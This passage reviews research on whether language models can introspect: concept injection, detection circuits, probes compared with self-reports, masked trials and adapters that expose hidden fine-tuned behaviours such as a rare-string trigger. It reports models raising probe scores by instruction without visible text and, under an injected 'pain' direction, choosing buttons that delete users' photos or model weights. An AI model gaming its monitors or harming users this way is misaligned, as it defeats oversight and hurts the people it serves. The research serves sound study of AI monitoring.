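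Another experiment is closer to testing for a stance, because it concerns what the model meant to say. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say this, and it usually apologised and called the answer an accident. But if he had injected the vector for "bread" before the planted answer, the model more often accepted the answer as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector at the later question instead had no similar effect. So the model apparently checks an answer against activations from before that answer, and someone who can edit those activations can make it accept an answer it didn't choose.

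Lindsey also tested whether models can deliberately control their activations. He told them to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between their activations and the vector for that word. The similarity was higher than when he told them not to think about the word, but even with that instruction it stayed above the level for words he hadn't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling them to. Lindsey notes that the effect may not require introspection. It matters for probes because an instruction can raise a decoded score without appearing in anything the model writes.

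### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the models normally answer "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

How much this excludes depends on how firm the "no" was. Let d be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If those are the only two answers, then

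P("yes") = 1/(1 + e^−d)

Suppose an injection adds 3 to d on every question. Where d was −10, the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.005% to 0.09%. Where d was −2, it rises from 12% to 73%. The same push toward "yes" can therefore reverse the answer to an uncertain question while leaving the answer to an obvious one at "no". Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Godet that found such a push in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. Injection raised the score for "yes" about as much when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was about injected thoughts. Godet also found above-chance detection on a task that didn't involve answering "yes" or "no", so the push can't be the whole explanation.

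Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that resemble the real one much more closely, and tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, injection made Qwen claim that *another* model had received an injected thought as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even at a layer where this happened less, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injected thoughts more often than it said "yes" to any of these control questions. So part of Qwen's apparent detection is a push towards "yes" in prompts of this kind, and only the rest can count as noticing.

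### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald found that the models reported injections more often than they correctly named the injected concept. With 821 concepts, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. The rate of correct naming was at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. There were no false alarms, but with only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

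When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. Lindsey had found that a Claude model trained to avoid refusals often named apples and elephants in trials where he had injected nothing. "Apple" therefore looks like a default guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

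Other experiments pulled detection and naming apart:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word, so that "Bread" appeared in the conversation for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4, and it caused no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
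- They measured when the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was in an early layer and after about 43 when it was in a later one.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When the models do name the concept, it is mostly because the continuing injection eventually makes them output the word. If natural states work the same way, a model that agreed about Sydney despite some internal conflict might report that something was unusual, but its description of the conflict would be a guess.

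### A denial that the inner layers contradict

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then switched the injection off, kept the resulting keys and values in the cache, and asked the model about the injection. To answer correctly, the model had to detect a trace in the cache that the text alone would not have produced.

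By default, the model answered "no". The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that argued that language models can introspect, explained how cached activations could make this possible, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. The average probability of "yes" then rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

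However, the logit lens showed that from about layer 48 of 64, "yes" was more likely after an injection than without one. Its probability approached 100% around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in sham trials. A test based only on written answers can therefore miss information that the model has computed.

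The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. The researchers scored 24 prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials:

balanced accuracy = (39.9% + 99.2%)/2 ≈ 69.6%

That score came from a prompt that accurately described the experiment and included the document. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model scored 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that someone had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept worked about as well as telling it the truth, so it apparently couldn't tell what had been done to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect injections, and a high rate may not hold for other prompts or models.

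Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Injection hardly changed the answers to questions with obvious answers. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection. With some prompts, the probability rose more for these commonly missed questions than for the question about injection. This would be expected if part of the effect is a general push towards "yes" that appears only when the model is unsure.

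Unlike Lederman and Mahowald, they found that the model had kept information about which concept was injected. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice from a late layer. They then measured the mutual information between the injected concepts and the model's choices, which would be 0 bits if the two were unrelated and 3.17 bits if the model were always right. It reached 1.66 bits with the best prompt. The model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

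Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace of the concept can persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The reading was most informative with a prompt for which detection was no better than chance.

### The circuit behind detection

Macar and colleagues looked for the components that lead a model to answer "yes" after an injection, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret.

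The researchers found a group of features in the later layers that promote the answer "no" and called them gates. The most important gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether they add or subtract the concept vector. Earlier in the network, hundreds of thousands of weaker features respond to injections in particular directions. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. Together, these features suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

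Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the top gates to their values from sham trials while leaving the injection in place, the hit rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced naming fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming depends largely on other parts of the network. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into sham trials produced false reports up to 25.1% of the time.

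The circuit is also evidence against the explanation that injection simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". If detection depended on how far a vector points along a single "yes" direction, reversing a vector that triggers detection should prevent it. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the vectors for pairs of easily detected concepts, in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" also made no real difference to detection. But many of the gates are active during negative answers to all kinds of questions, so the circuit could implement a general tendency to answer "no" that any sufficiently unusual state disrupts.

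Detection appears during the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish each stage. The base version and the version trained to imitate good answers often reported an injection whether or not there was one. The first version to distinguish the two cases was trained by direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce this ability, but training on pairs from any subject area did. The ability seems to be a by-product, since nobody was training the model to detect injections.

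Assistant training also seems to hide the ability to notice injected concepts. Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in activation space. Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma and injected concepts at half the usual strength. The hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, the rate of hits that also named the concept correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having internal states as they learn to refuse requests.

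The extra false alarms would matter outside the laboratory. If half of all calls contain an injection, 90% of the "yes" answers are correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 8% would be correct if one call in a hundred contained an injection, because calls without one are much more common.

In a final experiment, the researchers trained a single vector to make correct answers more likely and added it to the activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, this raised the hit rate by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false alarms. Because the vector was the same on every trial, it couldn't carry information about which trials contained an injection, so the rest of the network must already have computed that.

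### Reporting where the injection happened

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes-or-no question with one about position. They showed a model ten numbered words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the number or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so it couldn't depend on text the model had already generated. A push towards "yes" doesn't help in this test because it doesn't favour any of the ten positions.

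The table gives results for words numbered in order from 0 to 9. Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position after injecting a concept | Right answer ("none") on sham trials | Right position after injecting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 97% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 70% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 93% | 0.0% |

Performance depended heavily on the labels. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of sham trials.

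Two small groups of attention heads largely determine how the models answer. Zou and colleagues call the 32 in the middle layers gate heads, because resetting their outputs to the values from a sham trial made the models answer "none" despite the injection. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position the model names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

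Macar and colleagues had found that MLPs mattered but no single attention head mattered much. The results probably differ because the tasks do. To name a position, a model has to carry information from the affected word to the end of the prompt, and only attention moves information between tokens. In the earlier design, the injection already covers the tokens from which the model answers.

The last column of the table addresses another rival explanation, that models respond only to the size of the disturbance. The random vectors were as long as the concept vectors, yet they produced no more reports of an injection than sham trials did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise found almost no effect from random noise of matching size. In Lindsey's experiment, however, random vectors did trigger detection in Opus 4.1, but only on 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector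 at four times the usual strength.

Zou and colleagues also take their result as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, since such a detector should respond to any large deviation. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the team searched the models' English vocabulary for concepts that the models located well and kept the best 300, while the random vectors were not selected at all. The low scores for random vectors show that size alone isn't enough, but a detector could still respond to many kinds of anomaly and miss most random ones.

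The injections also came very early, right after the first layer in Llama and Gemma, where the activations still largely reflect the individual words. A vector added there may be closer to a distorted word than to a thought. When the concept word replaced a word in the text and nothing was injected, the models named its position in at most about 11% of trials, so they weren't simply picking out that word. But the researchers hadn't chosen the ten words for a common theme, so a new one would hardly have stood out.

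### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that an experiment must show both privileged access and second-order computation to establish introspection in a strong sense. Privileged access means the model can't get the answer from the input alone. Second-order computation means the report comes from a representation *about* another representation, such as "my normal state has changed".

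The first condition isn't enough for them, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. A reliable report isn't enough either. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length, and it would often be right without representing the activations as its own state.

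Singh and colleagues tested the first condition on two studies that don't use injection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had recorded Llama's activations on short descriptions of actions, split the descriptions into two groups by where their activations fell along a chosen direction, and shown the model examples labelled by group. The model could then predict the group for new sentences, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and it did as well as the model or better. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels used to find the direction, so that the direction was unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group.

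Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured the strength of each "belief" in the activations, sorted the measurements into three levels, and had the model predict the level. A classifier that received only the embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict in the prompt, matched or beat the models in all four comparisons. It predicted the strength of Gemma's trained belief correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something like how common the names are. A model asked how strongly it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia could rely on the same cue, and its answer might match a reading of its activations without depending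 on them.

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the input is the same on trials with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials that make the model's state unusual through the text alone, with no injection. In these trials, the user tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

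Given only two options, an injected thought or none, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary sham trials. But they also reported injected thoughts when the obsession came from the prompt. That answer is defensible, because neither option describes a state that comes from an instruction. When "manipulation of the text" was added as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose an injection, while Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed this version too.

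So these models' reports don't specifically track injections. Researchers disagree about whether that counts against introspection. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, and that passing their test wouldn't prove second-order computation either. Zou and colleagues regard noticing an anomaly as a possible first stage of introspection and exclude only a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. As evidence of a real monitor, Singh and colleagues would look for a feature that responds to the relevant kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for something else, such as hedging its answers. The feature would also have to do more than follow a cue like the length of the activation vector.

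For a developer who needs only self-monitoring, generic anomaly detection is a more serious problem than a lack of evidence for second-order computation. If a model gives the same report after an injection and after an odd instruction, she can't tell from its "yes" which one occurred, and if its next word is "apple", she still can't tell what the state was about.

### A year of replications

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the earlier experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results can be explained without introspection. The study also examined how accurate answers relate to the models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

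This verdict depends partly on where one places the burden of proof. Shiller assumes we shouldn't expect introspection from current training methods, and so treats an adequate alternative explanation as evidence against it. Someone who expected training to produce some self-monitoring could accept the same results and remain undecided.

The leading companies' models are the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't inject anything into them. Shiller therefore thinks researchers with access should have to show that these models differ from the open ones. Anthropic could start by giving Claude the three-option version of the test. Singh and colleagues couldn't do this because they lacked access to Claude's activations.

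## Self-reports compared with readings of the same state

When researchers plant a concept in a model, they can check its self-report against a known answer. They have no known answer for the states that developers most want to know about, such as whether a model is content at the end of a long conversation, so the only check on the model's self-report is a reading of its activations. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared self-reports with such readings for states that arise in ordinary conversations. Welfare assessments already ask models to rate their own sentiment as a number, but the few earlier studies that compared self-reports with probes read the activations only after asking the model.

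### Ratings and readings over ten turns

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The topics ranged from fixing a tap to free will. The researchers wrote 40 of the topics to bring out a particular mood, such as another rejected job application.

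For each model, they trained four difference-of-means probes: happy against sad, interested against bored, focused against distracted, and impulsive against planning. The training examples were the model's own answers to about twenty neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under system prompts telling it to adopt one mood or the other. To check the probes, they steered the models along each direction, and a separate model picked out the answer with the intended mood 63% to 97% of the time. They also told the models to reply, for example, as happily or as sadly as possible, and the probes scored these replies in the right order in all 32 combinations of model and mood.

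After every reply, they asked the model to rate how happy it was right now from 0 to 9, and did the same for the other moods. Instead of sampling a digit, they averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

A model that gives "5" a probability of 40% and "7" a probability of 60% has a self-rating of 6.2, the probability-weighted average. Each question went into a copy of the conversation, so later turns never contained it.

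Over the ten turns, the models' average self-ratings rose for all four moods, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The average probe readings of their replies rose only for impulsivity, and fell for happiness, interest and focus by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations.

Readings and ratings could still be linked within each turn despite their opposite trends. Martorell and Bianchi therefore removed the trend and checked whether a higher reading went with a higher rating at the same point in the conversation. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises for each standard deviation increase in the reading, averaged over the eight models. An "opening token" is the marker that opens the model's turn, from which the model computes the first token of its reply.

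| Where the probe reads | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Opening token of that reply | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Opening token of the answer to the rating question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Opening token of the next ordinary reply | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the rating's variance before the question and 8.4% after it. The link was positive and statistically significant in 13 combinations before the question and 19 after it. In those combinations, the probe explained 2.0% and 13.6% of the variance, respectively, but selecting the significant combinations inflates both figures.

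### How far the question moves the reading

To measure the effect of the question itself, Martorell and Bianchi compared the first token of the rating answer with the first token of the next ordinary reply. Both follow the same conversation except for the user's latest message.

displacement = (average reading after the rating question − average reading after the ordinary message) / (standard deviation after the ordinary message)

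The median size of this displacement was 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply, without mentioning mood, also moved the reading by a median of 3.1. Questions about how formal the reply was, or how happy the user seemed, had similar effects and on average moved the reading in the same directions.

The order of the conversations changed as well as their scores. A shift shared by every conversation would be fairly harmless, because the happier conversations would still have the higher scores. Readings at the openings of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The reading after the ordinary message had a median correlation of only 0.12 with the reading after the mood question, and 0.15 with the reading after the length question.

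All the questions also told the model to output only a number, which may be part of the cause. The reading at an opening token partly predicts the reply that follows, with median correlations of 0.32 to 0.45. A bare digit shows little interest or planning, so the probes may be picking up the format of the coming reply rather than a change of mood. A control that asks for a number but not a rating, such as a simple sum, would help separate these explanations.

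### Which state the rating follows

The ratings depend on the directions the probes read. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along a mood's direction throughout the call, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average difference in rating between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the mood.

Llama 3B was also steered during only part of the call. Steering the conversation before the question moved the reading over the last reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but hardly changed the model's ratings of its happiness, interest and impulsivity. Its rating of focus changed by 0.81 points. Steering only from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the effect of steering the whole call. The ratings apparently depended mostly on what the model computed from the question onwards, even though it could attend to the earlier tokens.

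Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply strengthened the link with the earlier reading only slightly, by at most 0.05, and made no significant difference for happiness.

The ratings also often failed to single out the state they were meant to measure. A rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations for each standard deviation on the interest probe, but by only 0.10 for each on the happiness probe. A model's rating of itself was linked almost as closely to its rating of the user's mood (0.27 to 0.38) as to its rating of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44), although the assistant is the model. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings did not follow the earlier reading any more closely.

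Even the stronger link between probe readings and ratings after the question is hard to interpret, because the model computes its rating in the same pass. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may be detecting the number the model is about to give rather than a mood. They used a single wording of each question, compressed the models to 4 bits, and didn't let them reason before answering, so other set-ups could give better ratings.

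### Asking and reading in the same call

Asking a model about its state affects only the readings from the question onward, because later tokens can't change the activations on earlier ones. A researcher can therefore ask and read in the same call if she takes her reading from tokens before the question. A reading taken after the question reflects the process of answering, so its agreement with the answer is weak evidence that the answer describes the earlier state. If she wants to continue the conversation, she should ask in a copy so that the question doesn't become part of the context for every later turn.

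A shift common to all answers cancels out of Lampinen and colleagues' margin score, but not out of a single score for happiness.

### Predicting a correct answer before it exists

Confidence is easier to check than happiness because a researcher can find out whether the model's answer was right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations of six open models at the last token of a question, before the model began its answer. They trained a difference-of-means direction to separate trivia questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong, then applied it to other kinds of question. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%.

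The table gives the AUROC for telling questions that the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

| Questions | Probe, five smaller models | Stated confidence, five smaller models | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
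| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.68 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On factual questions, the probe did better than stated confidence in every model, but on sums the largest model's stated confidence did better, so a self-report can sometimes be more informative than a probe.

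The trivia probe's performance on word problems was close to guessing. The same direction worked for sums, so mathematics itself isn't the obstacle. A word problem takes several steps, and success may depend on steps that the model hasn't taken when it finishes reading the question. But a direction trained on word problems did reasonably well on new ones, so the activations contain some relevant information. The trivia probe therefore fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion.

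Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict each model's success from a text embedding of the question, without using the model's activations. The classifier beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models. On the three other factual topics, which neither method had trained on, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. The activations therefore seem to contain information about which questions each model can answer, beyond how hard the question appears from its text.

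Comparing the probe with the model's self-reports favors the probe, because it learned from graded answers while the model got no feedback on its stated confidence. Still, about 160 graded questions were enough to train a good probe. It is also debatable whether a probe trained to predict success measures confidence. The best evidence that it does is that questions a model answered with "I don't know" got the lowest probe scores. Training counted those replies as wrong, but that doesn't explain why they scored below other wrong answers.

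Reports of confidence may arise differently from reports of mood. Martorell and Bianchi cite Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it answers and keeps it until someone asks. The mood ratings mostly followed activations that appeared only after the question.

### Masked trials

In all these comparisons, a disagreement could be the probe's fault. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, went back to planted changes, where the researcher knows the right answer, and combined several controls that earlier studies had mostly used separately. In a masked trial, a model works on an ordinary benchmark question while the researcher may or may not be altering its activations, and the model then has to say whether anything changed. Its answers have to beat three comparisons:

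- In sham trials, as in concept injection, the researcher alters nothing.
- In random trials the researcher adds a random direction that disturbs the output as much as the real change does. A model that notices only general damage will report both equally often.
- In the text-only condition, an unaltered copy of the model sees the text but not the altered activations. If it does as well, the report could have come from reading that text.

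A linear probe then shows whether the activations contained anything to report.

Earlier studies had matched their random directions to meaningful ones by length, but a random direction of the same length often disrupts a model less. Ferrara instead matched them by how much they shifted the probabilities of the next token, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The match was close for Qwen2.5-7B (0.231 for the random direction, 0.234 for the meaningful one). For Mistral-7B, the random direction was about 40% too disruptive, and for six other models Ferrara used only random directions of a fixed length.

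Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials on Qwen and Mistral, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is about chance. Reports were also no better than chance in a much smaller test of all eight models. At the altered layer, the probe told altered from unaltered activations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At later layers, it made no errors on 48 held-out examples.

Qwen answered "no change" almost every time, whether or not anything had changed. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower when something had changed, and separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found a hidden "yes" in a related model's inner layers. Here some of the signal reached the output, but only in the stated confidence, which a yes-or-no score ignores.

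The alterations limit what can be concluded from these results. They included setting part of the activations to zero, rescaling it and adding noise, so the model may have had no familiar state to recognise.

### An injected pain state

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, ran masked trials with a direction that should be easier to name. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding it made fine-tuned models press buttons that would delete a user's photographs or a model's weights in 50% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it. They hadn't studied whether a model in this state can report that state.

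Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and also tested both Qwen models with an adapter from the original study that removes their trained habit of denying feelings. While a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, he added the direction for pain, sadness or fear, one of three random directions matched to be equally disruptive, or nothing. The added vector was 0.3 to 1.5 times as long as a typical activation, compared with about 0.6 times in the original study. In a new turn, he asked the model what had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.

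He collected two reports on each transcript. For the first, he applied the injection again to the earlier tokens while the model reread them. For the second, he gave the model the same transcript, including any odd words the injection had made it write, but without the injection. A correct report counts as evidence of access to the state only if the model gives it with the injection and not from the text alone.

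Almost no trials met the standard. Tests of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models covered 108 combinations of emotion, strength and wording, with 120 tasks each. In 106 of them no trial did, and in the other two only one trial did. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials, half of them with the adapter. Removing the denial of feelings changed the answers, but not usefully. Under one wording, the smaller Qwen model then reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials under every condition, including trials with no injection.

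The information was still present at the last token before the report, where a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy when the injection was present in the earlier tokens. The same kind of probe reached 58% to 77% from the text alone.

In these trials, the injection was off while the model wrote its report, so Ferrara also ran trials with it on throughout the question and the answer. At about the original strength, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but it also did so in 38.3% of trials when he asked about the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At that strength, the injection was affecting whatever the model wrote. The models named pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often in self-reports than in judgements of the passage. The evidence was stronger for sadness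 and fear, which the models attributed to themselves more often than to the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons.

Another control showed that the text-only reports were a weak baseline, because models rarely reported an emotion that was often plain from the answers they were shown. When an uninjected model read answers written under the strongest pain injection as someone else's, it recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the configuration. When models saw such answers as their own and had to report on their own state, they named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials.

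### What the models did under the direction

The models' failure to report the state matters more if the direction affects their behaviour, so Ferrara tested this by having them choose between two buttons. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the user's photographs.

| Model and alternative button | No injection | Pain | Sadness | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adapter, turns on a desk lamp | 0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 22.5% |
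| With adapter, turns on a desk lamp | 0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 7.7% |
| Without adapter, does nothing | 0% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 18.8% |
| With adapter, does nothing | 0.2% | 73.3% | 62.1% | 8.9% |

The effect is much stronger for pain than for sadness when the alternative is the lamp, but this difference shrinks or disappears when the alternative is a switch that does nothing. One pair of buttons therefore isn't enough to show what a direction represents.

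The order of the options also matters. In a related task, one button was described as bringing the model relief but deleting all the user's files. With the pain direction injected, the 32-billion-parameter model without the adapter chose this button in 67.3% of trials when its description came first and in 9.4% when it came second. Without the injection, the model never chose the button in either order. Much of the effect in this task is therefore a bias towards whichever option comes first, and this bias appears only with the injection.

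Ferrara asked for a report after each choice in this task. Without the adapter, the 32-billion-parameter model named pain in none of 1,212 trials with the injection, including 373 in which it had just chosen to harm the user. The 7-billion-parameter model named pain after 15.2% of its harmful choices when it was given only the transcript, and this fell to 5.8% when the injection was added. The transcript's description of the buttons mentioned pain, which probably explains many of those reports.

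### How much the silence proves

"Pain" may be the wrong word for this direction. Ferrara had Llama complete neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" under several injections, and none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. At the higher strengths, nearly all the completions under the pain direction contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "stupid". A model that reported shame would arguably have been right, but shame wasn't one of the options. The missing option can't explain why the models mostly reported no change, and Ferrara found no better results in the smaller models when he let them describe their state freely.

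It is also unclear how much the direction concerns the model itself. It responds about twice as strongly to first-person sentences about pain as to third-person ones. But it responded more strongly to insults and threats aimed at the model than to the same words aimed at a coworker or the user in only some early and middle layers, and in the last layer the response to them was weaker.

How the models are asked could also affect their reports. Another Qwen model reported far more injections after Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a document on how models could introspect. Ferrara told the models that someone might have altered their activations, but his three main wordings don't explain how models could introspect, and the larger Qwen model received only those three.

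All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, whereas Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The states are also artificial, and a model that can't report an injected vector might still report a mood that developed over a conversation. Martorell and Bianchi found little sign of that, but their models were no larger.

### Training a model to report its state

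Ferrara also trained the models to report the injected states, using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In every training example, the model's answer was the one it had written without any injection, so only the activations could indicate the right report. After training on 80 tasks, the models named pain, sadness and fear correctly on all 40 held-out tasks, even under a wording they hadn't trained on. Without the adapters, they never named any of the three. The information was therefore available where the model forms its report, and a small change to the weights was enough to connect it to the right words.

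The skill hardly extended to new states. Ferrara also trained adapters on six directions, including pain, fear and joy, and tested them on five others. With the original wording, they named the new states in at most 6% of trials in Qwen2.5-7B and in none in Llama. Qwen's adapter reported sadness as pain in every trial and anger as fear in 70% of trials. Both wrong answers were the trained states whose directions were closest.

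Detecting a change generalised better than naming it. For *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara trained an adapter on 400 random directions to report only whether someone had altered the activations. It was right on all 100 trials with new directions and all 100 sham trials. But every alteration was of the same kind, at the same layer and the same three tokens, so the adapter may have learned to recognise only that kind of disturbance.

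Other trained reporters describe lasting tendencies instead of passing states. Fine-tuning can give a model a hidden behaviour, such as answering in French whenever a rare string appears in the prompt. In Chalmers's terms, this is a disposition stored in the weights that most calls never activate. Introspection Adapters, an existing method, trains one adapter on many models with known hidden behaviours and then attaches it to a new model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) instead trains a separate adapter, called SAR, for each model. SAR requires the data used to fine-tune that model.

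SAR starts from a direction for the hidden behaviour:

v(ℓ) = average of h(ℓ) on the fine-tuning prompts − average of h(ℓ) on neutral prompts

While the model answers general questions about itself, training pushes its activations towards this direction:

alignment loss = average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h(ℓ), v(ℓ)))

The loss is zero once the cosine reaches 0.2 in every layer used. Two further terms keep the answers coherent and discourage the model from performing the behaviour (for example, replying in French) instead of describing it.

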